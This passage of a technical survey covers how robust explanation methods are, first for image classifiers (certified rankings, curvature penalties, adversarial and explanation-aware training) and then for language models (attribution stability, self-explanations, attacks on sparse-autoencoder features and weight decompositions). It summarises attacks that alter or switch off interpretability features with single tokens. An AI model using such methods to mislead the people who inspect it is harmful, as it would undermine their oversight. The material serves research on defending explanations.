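Comparing the pixels ranked second and fifth is enough to guarantee that at least two of the top three pixels stay in the top three. If two of the three dropped out, the first or second pixel would be among them, and at least one of the two newcomers would come from fifth place or lower. In general, at least m of the top k pixels remain if the pixel ranked m is certain to stay ahead of the one ranked 2k − m + 1. In practice the shares come from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen level of confidence.

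The guarantee covers only small perturbations. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 90% and 10%, it holds up to an L2 length of 0.128. On a CIFAR-10 image, the usual budget of 8/255 allows a length of about 1.7. Covering that with the same shares would require noise with σ of about 1.36, more than the whole range from black to white.

Averaging gradients without a guarantee makes explanations more robust on some datasets but not others. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (2024), attacked the ranking of features in ordinary networks and measured what share of the top 50 stayed in place. On handwritten digits, the share was 59.0% for plain gradients, 67.9% for SmoothGrad and 82.8% for integrated gradients. On two graph datasets, however, SmoothGrad did worse than plain gradients, scoring 39.0% against 45.5% on one and 59.6% against 69.4% on the other.

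LIME needs a different remedy, because small perturbations change the boundaries of the image segments it scores. *SAFARI* tested LIME with the segments fixed to those of the original image. On MNIST, the typical probability that random noise changes the explanation fell from 69% to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 2.3% to below the smallest probability the method can report. However, a deliberate search on CIFAR-10 still found inputs whose explanations had almost no correlation with the original explanation. Someone who has only the altered image can't recover the original segments, but could use a fixed grid of squares, which should also keep the boundaries from moving.

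### Smoothing the network

An explanation can change quickly only where the network's output curves sharply. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) therefore tried three ways of reducing this curvature during training. They measured it by ‖H‖, the size of the matrix H of second derivatives of the score.

Softplus, the rounded ReLU described earlier, has a second derivative that never exceeds β/4. "Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame" (2019) used softplus only to compute the explanation. Training and running the network with softplus as well removes the risk of explaining a different model from the one in use.

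Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. For a single softplus neuron with weights w, the curvature is at most β/4 · ‖w‖², so halving the weights cuts this limit to a quarter. In a deeper network the limit depends on products of the weights in all the layers, so the reductions multiply.

A curvature penalty adds ‖H‖² to the quantity that training minimises:

new loss = ordinary loss + ζ · Σ ‖H(x)‖², summing over the training images

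For a CIFAR-10 image, H has over nine million entries, so computing it at every step would be too slow. Dombrowski and colleagues instead pick a random direction v and compute Hv, the rate at which the gradient changes in that direction. If the components of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length of Hv equals ‖H‖² on average. The penalty requires softplus because the second derivative of a ReLU is zero everywhere except at its corner.

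The table compares an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one that used all three techniques. It gives the average correlation between the map of an image and the map of a noisy copy, where the noise had a spread of 2.5% of the input range.

| Network | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | Layer-wise relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
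| Smoothed | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

All five methods became more robust. The last two were already robust, but this isn't necessarily a strength, since Dombrowski and colleagues cite work showing that many methods of this type produce explanations that barely depend on the network's parameters. Moderate settings of each technique left accuracy about the same or, for weight decay, improved it. Stronger settings reduced accuracy.

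The noise in the copies was random, although Dombrowski and colleagues call the copies "adversarially perturbed". The experiment therefore tests protection against accidental changes and doesn't show what an attacker could do.

### Accidents and attacks compared

*SAFARI* tests both on the same networks, comparing ordinary training with four alternatives: a penalty on the slope of the loss, a penalty on its curvature, both penalties together, and adversarial training. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results but omits the combined penalties, which did about as well as the curvature penalty alone. The probabilities are natural logarithms averaged over 100 images, from the sampling method described earlier, and runs stop at −100. The last column gives the average correlation with the original explanation in the worst case a genetic search found without changing the class.

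| Training | Test accuracy | Misclassified (log) | Changed explanation (log) | Lowest correlation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.8% | −31.55 | −18.63 | 0.02 |
| Slope penalty | 87.6% | −27.31 | −21.77 | 0.01 |
| Curvature penalty | 77.9% | −76.29 | −99.20 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 70.3% | −92.57 | −100 | 0.25 |

The curvature penalty cut the typical probability of a changed explanation from about 8 in a billion to less than 10⁻⁴³. The true probabilities may be lower still, because the average log probability was so close to the stopping point of −100 that nearly every image must have reached it. Yet within the same neighbourhoods, an adversarial search found explanations whose average correlation with the originals was only 0.08. The penalty therefore solves the problem for sensor noise but does very little against an attacker.

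Adversarial training did better against the search, but a correlation of 0.25 still counts as a changed explanation under *SAFARI*'s threshold of 0.4. The true worst case may be even lower, because the search misses many adversarial examples and so probably misses some of the worst explanations too. For the typical image, it found no misclassified input on this network, whereas Mądry and colleagues' gradient attack fooled a similarly hardened network on many images at almost the same budget.

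The loss in accuracy varies with the task. On MNIST, adversarial training reduced the typical probability of a changed explanation from 1 in 48 to about 1 in 3 trillion, while accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.9%. On CelebA's celebrity faces, the curvature penalty lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and brought the probability down to the stopping point, but the lowest correlation found was 0.09. Adversarial training raised that correlation to 0.55 but lowered accuracy by 12.8 points.

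### Training on attacks

Adversarial training usually tries to prevent changes of class. An obvious extension is to search for images that change the explanation and penalise that change too. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, compared the two approaches for Grad-CAM maps of CIFAR-10 images. One version of their extended loss is

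loss = classification loss on x′ + λ · d(E(x′), E₀(x))

where x′ is the altered image, E the current network's explanation, E₀ the explanation from the network before hardening, and d the average squared difference between the two maps. The comparison with E₀ stops the network from succeeding by producing the same map for every image, a weakness that Hahnemann and colleagues point out in an earlier method, RAR.

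The team hardened networks with three established methods. PGD-AT trains directly on adversarial examples. TRADES trains on the original images and penalises differences between the network's outputs for the original and altered copies. MART also gives more weight to images that the network tends to get wrong. The team then tried to turn each image's map into a square without changing the class, using a budget of 8/255 and 500 search steps. Seven people had judged sample maps to decide how close to a square counted as a success. The extended versions in the table were trained on this same attack.

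| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under an attack on the class | Maps turned into a square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9% | 4.9% | 99.8% |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 45.5% | 0.3% |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 41.2% | 0.3% |
| MART | 74.6% | 49.1% | 0.1% |
| PGD-AT, extended | 71.0% | 16.2% | 99.9% |
| TRADES, extended | 88.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| MART, extended | 83.5% | 21.7% | 69.2% |

Training against changes of class almost eliminated the attack on the explanation, while two of the three extended versions largely failed to stop it. The extended versions also took about six times as long to train. Poor tuning may partly explain the two failures, since Hahnemann and colleagues say their search for good settings was satisfactory only for TRADES. They left other explanation methods, larger networks and larger images to later work because even this study took over 16,000 GPU hours.

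Networks trained against attacks highlighting the left half of an image also resisted attacks highlighting the right half, and vice versa. A defender may therefore not need to guess which false explanation an attacker will choose.

An explanation map can also stay steady while the network changes what it relies on. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, raise this objection to training that only aligns Grad-CAM maps. They instead find the image regions that most affect the output and train the network to use the matching regions when the image is flipped. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, this raised their stability score from 0.14 to 0.27 and lowered accuracy by only 0.28 percentage points. Flips are plainly visible, so the result is weak evidence about adversarial examples, but the objection also applies to them.

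Adversarial training has drawbacks besides lower accuracy. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, reviews evidence that it widens accuracy gaps between classes and makes it easier to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Adversarial training often makes the features learned in image classification easier for people to interpret, but it can make explanations less faithful for other kinds of data, where robust features need not match anything people perceive.

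### Protecting the ranking

Users often see only the top few features, and a small overall change in a map can still replace many of them. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one altered map was closer to the original by L2 distance than another, yet it kept only 36% of the top 50 pixels, while the more distant map kept 92%. Their training method, R2ET, therefore widens the gaps between the scores of the top k features and the rest. If Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, training minimises

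ordinary loss − λ₁ · Σ (Iᵢ − Iⱼ) + λ₂ · ‖H‖, summing over every i in the top k and every j outside it

The first added term widens the gaps in importance between features, and the second limits how quickly those gaps can close. Chen and colleagues prove that features i and j can't swap places in the ranking under any perturbation smaller than the gap between them divided by the fastest rate at which that gap can shrink nearby. CLEVER applies the same reasoning to gaps in class scores, and the fastest rate is as hard to find here as it is there.

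The table shows the share of top features that remained at the top after an attack on the ranking. It covers the top 8 features for the first two datasets and the top 50 for the others. Adult and Bank contain tabular data, and ADHD contains graphs.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training | Gap term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6% | 87.1% | 68.4% | 97.5% | 92.1% |
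| Bank | 83.0% | 78.4% | 80.0% | 100% | 80.4% |
| MNIST | 59.0% | 85.2% | 56.0% | 82.8% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5% | 77.1% | 61.6% | 67.3% | 75.0% |
| ADHD | 45.5% | 58.2% | 59.4% | 60.7% | 71.6% |

The gap term helps most on the tabular datasets, where it works better alone than with the curvature penalty. On the two image datasets, the curvature penalty accounts for most of the improvement, and on CIFAR-10 it beats the combination. A variant of R2ET that considers only the closest pairs of features reached 78.0% on CIFAR-10, less than a percentage point better than the curvature penalty.

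Chen and colleagues also examined individual records from COMPAS, another tabular dataset, to see what makes an explanation hard to attack. The number of steps an attack needed to swap the first pair of features correlated at 0.89 with the average gap around the record, but at only 0.06 with the curvature. The network had already been trained with a curvature penalty, so curvature may have varied too little to matter. Still, the result suggests checking how close the last feature shown and the first one omitted are in score before relying on a list of top features.

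Adversarial training did poorly in Chen and colleagues' study, which appears to conflict with Hahnemann and colleagues' results. But the two studies trained on different attacks. Chen and colleagues used a fast version of adversarial training, with inputs chosen to scramble the ranking rather than change the class. Hahnemann and colleagues also got unreliable results when they trained on attacks that changed only the explanation. Training on attacks that change the class seems to make explanations more stable.

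### Does a robust classifier have robust explanations?

Robust predictions do not guarantee robust explanations, or vice versa. The gradient map of the earlier linear image classifier can never change, although a tiny perturbation changes the predicted class. Conversely, at (0.50, 0.49), no change of less than 0.2 per feature can alter the larger-of-two classifier's prediction, but a change of 0.01 flips its gradient.

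In trained networks, the robustness of predictions and the robustness of explanations often improve together. Low curvature limits how far the gradient can turn, and low curvature and a gentle slope together limit how far the score can fall. *SAFARI* reports a "strong correlation" between the two kinds of robustness. On MNIST, its five training methods rank in the same order by probability of misclassification as by probability of a changed explanation. On CIFAR-10, the two rankings differ only in the order of one pair, because the slope penalty made misclassification slightly more likely and changed explanations slightly less likely. But five networks per dataset is a small sample, and four of the five came from methods that tend to flatten the loss, which would improve both kinds of robustness even if neither caused the other.

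*Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) tested the link between the two with a training method that adjusts how sharply a measure of explanation change varies around each input. The method changed the robustness of the explanations without affecting the robustness of the classification.

Hahnemann and colleagues' extended version of TRADES shows even more clearly that a network can have stable explanations with hardly any protection for its predicted class. Attackers could turn only 0.2% of its explanation maps into a square. When they tried to change the maps in any way they could, the average squared change was 0.040, compared with 0.329 for an ordinary network. But its accuracy under an attack on the predicted class was only 9.6%.

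Hahnemann and colleagues did not find the reverse case in their experiments. Every network trained on attacks that changed the class also resisted the square, with an attack success rate of at most 1.6%. These results suggest that making the class robust also makes Grad-CAM maps steadier, but that steady maps are little evidence of a robust class. The researchers don't know why the benefit runs in this direction. The benefit may be weaker for other types of explanation. After PGD-AT, the worst Grad-CAM maps they found with the class unchanged had an average correlation of 0.86 with the originals, far above *SAFARI*'s 0.25. *SAFARI*'s figure appears to be for gradient × input, which scores every pixel separately, whereas Grad-CAM maps are coarse.

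Even in hardened networks, an attack can change the predicted class while largely preserving the explanation. When an attack had to change the class and keep the Grad-CAM map, the PGD-AT network's accuracy fell to 35.0%, and the maps had an average correlation of 0.88 with the originals. Adding a requirement can't make an attack easier, so the 45.5% in the table probably reflects a weaker search. Stronger classifiers exist, but even Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which set the record on the public leaderboard RobustBench in 2024, misclassified more than a quarter of the attacked images.

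## How are explanations of language models tested?

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one and adds it to the text. Each step is a classification with tokens as the classes, so the earlier definitions apply. They don't apply directly to a whole answer, because there is no fixed list of possible answers and two answers can mean the same thing in different words. Most systems also pick tokens partly at random, so one prompt can produce many answers.

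Anyone who rewords a prompt needs to know how much the answers vary without rewording. The usual measure of this variation is cosine similarity. A separate network turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and two lists that point in the same direction score 1. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 42 models answered 30 questions and their paraphrases 20 times each. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings.

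### Important words in the prompt

A feature attribution for a language model scores the words of the prompt, but someone must first choose which output the scores explain. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) allow this output to be the probabilities of the next token, the token the model picked, or a longer passage.

SHAP scores words using Shapley values. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the guarantees of the Shapley value assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input. One guarantee is that a word with no effect scores zero. But SHAP compares outputs with and without the word, and if the model samples both, they can differ by chance and give the word a nonzero score. Explaining the next-token probabilities instead avoids this problem. For open-ended answers,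 *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) reports no known well-founded theory of Shapley values.

Attributions shift when people reword the input. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) tested SHAP on BERT, a language model used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Paraphrasing lowered a stability score from 0.110 to 0.095 on one test set, and the scores SHAP gave to words changed even where the predicted class stayed the same.

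*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) tested explanations of three models on ten prompts. It listed the words each explanation marked as important before and after a small, irrelevant change to the prompt, then divided the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap was 0.62 for a version of GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. Two five-word lists that share three words have an overlap of 0.43. Ten prompts are too few to rank the models, all of which are now old.

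A more practical test is to take a chat that ended in an unsafe reply and identify which of the user's messages led to it. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) paraphrased the user's messages but kept the model's replies the same, so only the explanation could change. The test conversations had labels for the right messages. The F1 score for finding them, which accounts for both missed and wrongly named messages and has a maximum of 100, fell from 61.9 to 46.9. Accuracy at finding the right passages fell only from 91.4 to 88.0.

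Rewording a prompt can even change which attribution method looks more faithful. In *ICE* (2026), scores based on GPT-2's attention (the weights it gives to other tokens) beat gradients by 10.7 percentage points with one sentiment prompt but lost by 11.8 with a shorter one. GPT-2 could hardly do the task, as it was right only 52% and 59% of the time on those prompts. A stronger model might give steadier results.

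Sengupta and colleagues blame much of the instability on repetition. Suppose a prompt contains "answer in French" twice. Deleting either copy changes nothing, so a method that deletes one piece at a time gives both copies zero, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Their own score, RISE, measures how much information each piece adds about the output once the rest of the prompt is known:

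RISE(Cᵢ) = I(Cᵢ; T | the other pieces) / the sum of this quantity over all pieces

Here Cᵢ is a piece of the prompt, T is the output and I is conditional mutual information. Sengupta and colleagues report steadier scores than older methods gave. They also argue that redundant text leaves the scores of the original pieces unchanged, but adding an exact copy of a piece can change its score. If "answer in French" is the only piece that matters, it scores 1. By a corollary in the same paper, if the prompt also contains an exact copy, both copies score 0, even though the output still depends only on that instruction.

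### The model's own account

A language model can also explain its own answer. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) has models list the most important words, black them out, or rewrite the input so that the answer would change. To test an explanation, the researchers edit the input accordingly and check in a separate session whether the answer changes.

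Studies that ask models to rewrite an input so that their own answer changes have had mixed results. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tend to flip the answer trivially, and that they face a trade-off between flipping it and changing little of the input. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models flipped their own answers more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size, and the rewrites stayed close in meaning to the originals. These findings are compatible because a rewrite can stay close in meaning and still go well past the point where the answer flips.

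Better evidence exists that these accounts contain real information about the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict what a model would do on a related input, given either its own explanation of an answer or a different model's explanation of the same answer. The model's own explanation helped more in all five model families. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave, but gave different reasons. All five predictors were right about GPT-5.2's next answer when given its own explanation and wrong when given Claude's. Günther and colleagues left this kind of probable inference to later work.

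*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that such tests overlook the possibility that an answer flipped because of random sampling or the model's sensitivity to phrasing, not because of the words the explanation named. Explanations are also sensitive to phrasing. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) found that models deciding whether two database records describe the same thing often gave conflicting explanations of the same decision when the prompt asked for them differently.

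### Do answers and reasons move together?

In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) changed only the patient's pronouns in medical questions and compared GPT-4.1's reasoning. The average similarity was 0.84 to 0.86, depending on the pronouns, and about 5% of pairs fell below 0.73 to 0.75. In some of the samples they read from around that lower level, the model kept the same diagnosis but stressed a different symptom or reordered the next steps.

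The pronouns may not have caused this. When the models in *Artificial Hivemind* answered the same prompt twice, their answers also had a similarity of about 0.85, though the tasks in that paper were different. A patient's sex can also matter medically, in which case different reasons may be correct.

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) edited programming prompts step by step, first hiding the function's name and then replacing ordinary words with jargon. More than half of the rationales whose similarity to the original fell to 0.70 or lower still came with code that passed the original tests. The paper concludes that the model was reusing its old algorithm while describing a new task. That is plausible, but different algorithms can pass the same tests, and a rationale that repeats the prompt's jargon will look different even if its argument is the same.

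*Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) gives the model its own answer and has it generate the reasoning. After imperceptible changes to the input, models frequently kept the correct answer but gave inconsistent or nonsensical reasoning. This happened more on multi-step and common-sense problems than on logical ones. Models may reason less carefully when they already have an answer, so the result may not apply to models that reason before answering.

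Explanations can also fail in the opposite way, by staying nearly the same when the answer changes. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave eight models factual questions with a document that contained a false answer. One prompt presented the document as a source the user had found, and another told the model to rely on its own knowledge. In the 71 cases where a model gave opposite answers to the two prompts, the similarity between its two explanations was 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the answer stayed the same and 0.140 for unrelated questions. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed reliably with its answer.

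In one pair, Claude considered whether Tsutomu Seki was a politician. Both times it recalled a Japanese astronomer who had discovered comets and taught guitar, but it accepted what the document said in one case and rejected it in the other.

These prompts differ in their instructions as well as their wording, so a change of answer can be reasonable. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which may be where the model states the reason for its choice. A single "not" can reverse a conclusion while barely changing cosine similarity. The experiment clearly shows that models repeat the same facts for opposite answers, but it is weaker evidence that they give the same reasons.

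### Features inside the model

Other explanations describe the model's internal activity. They use sparse autoencoders, the networks with which Gorton and Lewis rebuilt a layer's activity from a few features. The autoencoder computes thousands of features z from the activity h, few of them active at once:

z = φ(Wh + b)

The autoencoder learns W and b, and φ sets most entries of z to zero. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, and they treat the list of active features as a summary of what the model is processing.

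*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tests how much one token can alter that list. Its measure is the max-sensitivity described earlier, except that it counts edited tokens instead of using a norm and compares explanations by their top-k overlap. The attack replaces or appends one token, searching for the token that changes the features most.

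For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the attacks cut the overlap to roughly 20% to 30%, averaged over every position in the text. An attacker who picks the best position should do at least as well. Attacks aimed at single features could switch off about 90% of those targeted.

Ordinary edits also changed the top features. When another model replaced one word with a synonym, 66% to 73% of the top features remained, depending on the model and autoencoder tested. But none of the individual features that Li and colleagues had selected switched on or off, so much of the change may involve minor features near the cut-off.

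They conclude that the autoencoder is fragile and the language model is not. To support this, they trained a simple classifier to read one broad property from the model's activity, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attack, the share of texts in which the classifier missed the property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. This shows that the broad property survived, but the rest of the activity may still have changed, as it should if the new token introduced a new idea.

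Features seem more stable when tests measure their effect on the model's output. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used indirect object identification, a task in which a model completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a pen to". Switching off a feature tied to a particular name reduced the correct name's lead over the other name by 0.89 on average. When the sentences used new places and objects, the reduction was 0.79, although some features' effects weakened more than others.

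### Fewer features after adversarial training

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) uses the same task to test whether adversarial training makes a language model easier to explain. Elimadi trained two copies of GPT-2 Small further on the same text, and also trained one of them against small perturbations of the numbers that represent each token. Both copies still chose the right name more than 99% of the time.

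The adversarially trained model needed 276 features to cover 90% of the attribution, compared with 343 for the standard model. It needed fewer because it had fewer features active at the relevant words, 1,196 compared with 1,612. The share of active features needed was similar, at 23.1% for the adversarially trained model and 21.3% for the standard model.

Elimadi then counted how many connections between the model's parts were enough to reproduce its behaviour.

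| Behaviour recovered | Connections, standard | Connections, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Fewer features went with a smaller mechanism only when the explanation had to be very accurate. Elimadi cautions that the results cover one small model, one kind of adversarial training and only one task on which both models did equally well. On a second task, comparing years, the adversarially trained model used 63 features and the standard one used 90, but the adversarially trained model also did worse on the task, which could explain the difference. The experiment also didn't test whether the 276 features stayed the same when the prompts were reworded, so it measured the explanation's length but not its stability.

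### Switching off the parts that an explanation calls unused

An explanation of a model's internal parts implies that the parts it leaves out don't matter. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, test this by keeping the input fixed and letting an adversary alter the model. They split the weights of a small language model into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. About 10,000 pieces are in use overall, and the explanation at each position in a text names 205 on average. A second network gives each piece an importance g from 0 to 1, and the adversary multiplies the piece by

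m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays on. If g = 0, the adversary can keep the piece, weaken it or remove it. This is the test for a sufficient feature set, applied to the model's parts instead of the input.

Removing all the unused pieces at once would be a weaker test. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both seem unused, but removing only the first lowers the score by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues add that someone could invent one piece per text, each reproducing the model's output on only that text. Every explanation would pass the weaker test, but together the pieces would form a lookup table that wouldn't show how the model works.

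The damage is the KL divergence, Σ p · log(p/q), where p is the original probability of each possible next token and q is its altered probability. It is zero when the probabilities do not change.

| Steps in the adversary's search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Random choices of r did far less harm, as random noise does in an image. They raised the model's average prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.84.

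Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, however, because even unused parts of a network with superposition interfere slightly. Suppose 10,000 unused parts each randomly add 0.01 to a score or subtract 0.01 from it. Their effects mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 1 in either direction. If an adversary removes only the parts that subtract, the rest add about 5,000 × 0.01 = 50. To withstand this, an explanation would have to list nearly every part, which would make it too long to be useful.

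Their remedy is to make the adversary use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find a systematic flaw and can't exploit the noise in one text. The results in the table already include this restriction, so the collapse at 160 steps is unlikely to be noise. Bushnaq and colleagues agree that their method should be more robust, but they don't have a full answer to how robust it needs to be. They suggest that an explanation should withstand the removals that people would realistically make, such as deleting a model's knowledge of biology, on the inputs those people care about. This standard is sensible for editing a model if people can foresee which removals they will want.

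### Which earlier definitions carry over

The definitions that Noppel and Wressnegger built from restrictions and constraints still work, but each kind of explanation needs its own distances.

| Explanation | Small change | Same output | Comparison of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important words | Synonym or paraphrase | Same class, or similar text | Overlap of top words |
| Model's own account | Paraphrase | Same answer, or code that passes the same tests | Similarity of meaning |
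| Autoencoder features | One token | Main property still readable from the activity | Overlap of top features |
| Pieces of the weights | Scaling the unused pieces | Small KL divergence | None, as the explanation stays fixed |

Synonym swaps fit the earlier definitions best because they form a finite neighbourhood, which allows proofs and sufficient feature sets. *S-GBT* (2026), for example, takes each word's synonyms from the words with the most similar numerical representations, and aims to prove that no combination of these synonyms changes the class. Nobody can list all the paraphrases of a prompt, so studies can only sample them, and any probability they report depends on who or what wrote the paraphrases.

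The Lipschitz bound is easier to satisfy for text than for images, because for text it holds whenever the difference between explanations is bounded. Two different texts are always at least one edit apart, so if their explanations never differ by more than τ, the bound holds with K = τ.

"Same output" and "changed explanation" both need a correction for chance when the model samples its text. One way is to subtract the difference between two runs on the same prompt:

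change due to rewording = average d(E(x′), E(x)) − average d(E₁(x), E₂(x))

where E₁ and E₂ are explanations from separate runs. The same correction works for answers. With 1 minus the similarity as the distance, the answers in *Artificial Hivemind* differed by 0.219 across paraphrases and by 0.179 without any rewording, so the paraphrases account for only 0.04.
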